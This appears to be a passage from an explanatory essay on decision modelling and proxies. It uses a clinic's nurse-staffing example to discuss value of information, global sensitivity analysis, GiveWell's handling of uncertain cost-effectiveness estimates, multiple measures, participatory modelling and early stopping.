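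A model can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. The staffing question requires a prediction, because nobody has seen this clinic with two nurses. The model's match with recorded waits is better evidence that it describes the clinic with one nurse than that it predicts waits with two. The gap between description and prediction can be large. In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that leading exchange-rate models forecast no better than the assumption that rates would stay the same.

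Stating a model's purpose can stop people from using it for a job it wasn't built to do. In the Cévennes National Park in southern France, farmers played a role-playing game about pine trees spreading over their pastures. Some then wanted to use the computer model behind the game to plan their land management. That model was meant to help people discuss the problem, so the researchers designed a new version with a more detailed map.

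Readers may still ignore a stated purpose. Donella Meadows and the other modellers behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that their graphs were not exact predictions, but many people read the graphs as forecasts and criticised them on that basis. The modellers were partly responsible, because they recommended the model to decision-makers without explaining how to use it.

### Enough to settle the decision

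A written purpose helps a modeller to leave things out, but the modeller still has to know when to stop. In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), the decision analyst Lawrence Phillips proposed that the people who have the problem build the model with specialists and keep developing it for as long as its results make them uneasy. They also vary the assumptions to see what changes. Once this gives them no new intuitions, the model is "requisite", meaning it contains enough to solve the problem.

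*Requisite decision modelling* (1982) describes a company whose product the government might soon ban. The company could keep making that product or introduce an improved one, which would survive the ban but might lose customers to rivals that used microchips. The directors made their assumptions more and more pessimistic until the model favoured the old product. By that point, none of them believed all the assumptions, so they had good reason to prefer the new product without a more precise forecast of its sales.

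The result depends on which assumptions the directors changed, since a more believable combination might have reversed the choice sooner. Using unease to decide when to stop is also risky, because an anxious board may never stop and a confident one may stop on the first day. Directors who share a mistaken belief are also unlikely to have new intuitions about it. A case like this can show that a group reached a decision it was comfortable with, but not that the other product would have done worse.

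The value of information is a more exact test. It is the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. For something they could learn with certainty, it is

value of information = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

where a is the choice, θ is the unknown quantity, and U(a, θ) is how well the choice turns out for each value of θ. E stands for the average over all values of θ, weighted by their probability, and max means picking the best choice. The first term describes someone who learns θ and then chooses, and the second describes someone who chooses now. The difference is zero unless some possible answer would change the choice.

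Suppose the clinic's manager thinks the average number of arrivals could be anywhere from 9 to 11 patients an hour. The same queueing formulas give an average wait of 15 to 55 minutes with one nurse and about 1 minute with two. Say that a second nurse costs $200 a day and that missing the 10-minute target does $300 of harm a day. Then, at every arrival rate in the range, hiring costs $200 and not hiring costs $300. The manager would hire with or without a better estimate, so both terms equal −$200 and the estimate is worth nothing. If the car park could only shift arrivals within this range, simulating it would also be worth nothing.

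Other uncertainties may still be worth resolving. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the clinic's records count the nurse's breaks as time with patients. If they do, and 10 patients arrive an hour, one nurse keeps the average wait to 8 minutes. A manager who has to decide now should still hire, because hiring costs $200 a day and not hiring costs an average of $270. Checking first would lower the average cost to $180, because the manager would hire only nine times in ten. The check is worth $20 a day, or $5,000 over 250 working days, and somebody with a stopwatch could probably do it in an afternoon.

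GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities to donors, reasons similarly when deciding whether to pay for research. Its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) explains that it had not funded more surveys of vitamin A deficiency because they cost between $1.5 million and $4 million per country, which is a lot compared with the grants they might improve.

The formula follows from the definition of expected value, so it needs no experimental support. But whether it helps people make better decisions depends on what they put into it. If nobody suspects the clinic's records are wrong, the calculated value of checking them is zero. The calculation can also become a project of its own. A modeller could easily spend a week estimating the probability that the records are wrong, when they could find out in an afternoon with a stopwatch.

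### Varying everything at once

The manager can also ask somebody else to test the model. The usual test is a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how much the results change. Many modellers vary one input at a time, but this can miss the worst cases. Suppose the clinic's arrival rate could be between 9 and 11 an hour, and a nurse's service rate between 11.5 and 12.5. With one nurse, the average wait is up to 55 minutes if only the arrival rate varies, and up to 35 if only the service rate does. But if arrivals are at their highest and service is at its slowest, the average wait is 115 minutes.

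A global sensitivity analysis varies everything uncertain at once, so it finds such combinations. In this case it would also reassure the manager, because even in the best case one nurse misses the target, with a wait of 12 minutes, while two nurses keep the wait under 2 minutes even in the worst case.

In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) ask anyone who relies on a model to demand an analysis of this kind. They also want modellers to resist needless complexity, match the model to its purpose and context, consider the effects of publishing a number, and admit what they don't know. The manifesto's 22 authors include Wendy Espeland and Theodore Porter, whose work on numbers Nguyen draws on.

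Their extreme example of complexity is a model of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste. The model had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to predict safety over a million years. But estimates of how long water would take to seep down to the waste differed by a factor of about a thousand. Until somebody reduced that uncertainty, detail elsewhere in the model could do little to make its predictions more reliable.

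Saltelli and colleagues chose examples like this one to support their case, and they do not test whether following the five principles leads to better decisions. Their best example of successful modelling is weather forecasting, where modellers have checked millions of forecasts against the actual weather. This suggests regularly checking forecasts against results may matter more than any set of principles, though a clinic that hires one nurse has only one forecast to check.

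Persuading modellers to adopt such principles is also difficult. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that modellers often skip global sensitivity analysis and that few have adopted the existing guidelines for modelling infectious diseases. Saltelli told UOC (2020), the website of the Open University of Catalonia, that he had expected more criticism of the manifesto because many modellers are committed to building bigger models.

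People also learn little from a sensitivity analysis if they vary the inputs by arbitrary amounts. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization predicted up to 190,000 deaths in Africa. According to Saltelli and colleagues, that figure came from a scenario that raised ten uncertain probabilities by 10 percent each, with no grounds for choosing 10 percent or for treating all ten as equally uncertain. A useful analysis starts with an estimate of how wrong each input could be.

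### Why GiveWell doesn't take its estimates literally

GiveWell wants its donors' money to do as much good as possible, and builds models to estimate how much good each charity does per dollar. These estimates are proxies for that goal, and GiveWell has explained for years why it doesn't simply fund whatever scores highest. GiveWell (2011) supported maximising the good done per dollar, but argued that estimating it directly was not the best way to do so.

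GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates are uncertain partly because of their inputs. Researchers must judge how much extra income is worth as much as a year of healthy life, and the data can be poor. GiveWell noted that the World Health Organization put malaria deaths in Africa in 2015 at 394,000, while another respected institute put them at about 630,000. GiveWell therefore treated a difference between two charities as meaningful only if one appeared at least two or three times as cost-effective as the other. In a contest GiveWell held for its critics, Bates proposed changes that would move its estimates by about 30 percent on average and put a different charity in first place. A donor who follows the older rule would not switch charities over a difference that small.

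GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) gives a statistical reason, using a website that ranks beers. The site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97

while a beer with 200 reviews that average 4.75 gets 4.70. The second beer ranks higher because its score rests on far more evidence.

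This kind of adjustment addresses regressional failure, in which part of the top option's score is due to noise. It would correctly halve the score of the best of the clinic's 1,000 rotas but leave the rotas in the same order, because their scores are all equally noisy. It changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others, as they usually are with charities.

Donors can't count reviews of a charity, so somebody has to judge how far to adjust the estimate of its cost-effectiveness. One critic, Noah Haber, proposed giving each input a range and ranking charities by a deliberately pessimistic result, such as the 20th percentile. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains why GiveWell prefers to reduce the doubtful inputs. For example, GiveWell cuts the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87 percent. It admits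 that it can't tell whether such adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, because nobody observes the true values.

The evidence is better for what some of GiveWell's other checks changed. In 2023 it looked for faults in its research on its four top charities and concluded that its models had become too complex. The main model for mosquito nets had 225 lines, and GiveWell thought such complexity had led to at least two errors. It later reviewed about $340 million of grants and estimated that the exercise had led it to make roughly $37 million of grants it would otherwise have passed over, and had stopped it from making about $20 million of others.

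Most of this came from comparing several sources of data on how many people a disease kills, which accounted for $34 million of the grants made and $14 million of those prevented. GiveWell also wrote simplified versions of its models, of 15 to 25 lines each, and began checking that its assumptions were consistent across charities. It documented no changes to its grants from either step.

This result counts against simplicity as the main cure, though GiveWell had made little progress in simplifying the full models. A short version may also prevent mistakes that nobody would record. These are GiveWell's own rough estimates, and a changed grant is not necessarily a better one. Few organisations publish anything similar about their remedies.

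The warning can become routine. GiveWell still advises readers that its estimates "should not be taken literally", but a donor can skip that sentence and copy the number. A rule to ignore small differences between estimates is a stronger safeguard, because it can change where the money goes.

### More measures, and a say in the goal

Comparing several sources also helps with proxies. Suppose the clinic's manager gets a second score for each of the 1,000 rotas, as noisy as the first but with independent errors, and picks the rota with the best average. The winner's true value rises from about 2.3 to about 2.6. If both scores come from the same faulty records, they share errors, so the second adds little.

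Using several measures may also help people remember the goal. In the surrogation experiments, managers whose pay depended on several measures were less likely to mistake a measure for the goal. The experiments were short, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts for years in a real job. Extra measures also don't protect work that none of them covers. If the clinic tracks waits, costs and return visits, its staff still aren't rewarded for being kind to a frightened patient.

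Organisations often undo the benefit of using several measures by combining them into a single score. The magazine ranking that changed American law schools was a weighted combination of many measures, and schools chased it as they would have chased any other number. Managers are more likely to keep the benefit if they look at the measures separately.

Another approach is to let people help choose the goal. In a similar test, managers who had helped select a strategy surrogated less. Field experience also supports this approach, though less directly. In Nan Province in northern Thailand, cattle herders were in conflict with government agencies that wanted to restore the forest. Researchers had both sides help design a simulation of the land, although some officials had at first refused to meet the herders. At the herders' request, the researchers added new ways of rotating pastures, and the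 two sides later planned a joint field experiment.

The simulation seems to have helped them trust each other, but that is little evidence that its forecasts were right. People who have helped build a model may trust it more than the evidence warrants. The most powerful participants can also dominate the discussion, and a manager who has already chosen a target can still hold a meeting to ask for everyone's views. Participants can tell whether a consultation is genuine by whether it changes anything, as it changed the herders' simulation.

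### Stopping the search early

A person can also pursue a proxy for a while and then stop. This helps when the proxy fails outside its familiar range, or when a few scores contain very large errors, like the typing errors in the rota scores. With ordinary noise, stopping early only makes the rota worse, so the manager needs to know which kind of error is likely before choosing this remedy.

Statisticians have a well-tested version of this for predictive models. They fit the model to part of the data, check it against the rest as they go, and stop when its errors on the held-back data start to rise. This catches a model that has begun to fit noise, but it can stop too soon in double descent, where the error would have fallen again. It also works only if the held-back data resemble the situation where people will use the model, and the clinic's one-nurse records do not.

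The check loses its value if the modeller uses it to pick the best of many versions, because part of the winning version's score will be due to luck. The modeller then needs fresh data to find out how good that version is.

When there is nothing to check against, the manager can set a limit on time or money. A two-week deadline would have kept the car park fairly small. But a deadline is an even cruder proxy than fit, because it is unrelated to whether the question has been answered. A modeller who has the answer on the first afternoon may still use the full two weeks, since the clinic has agreed to pay for them.
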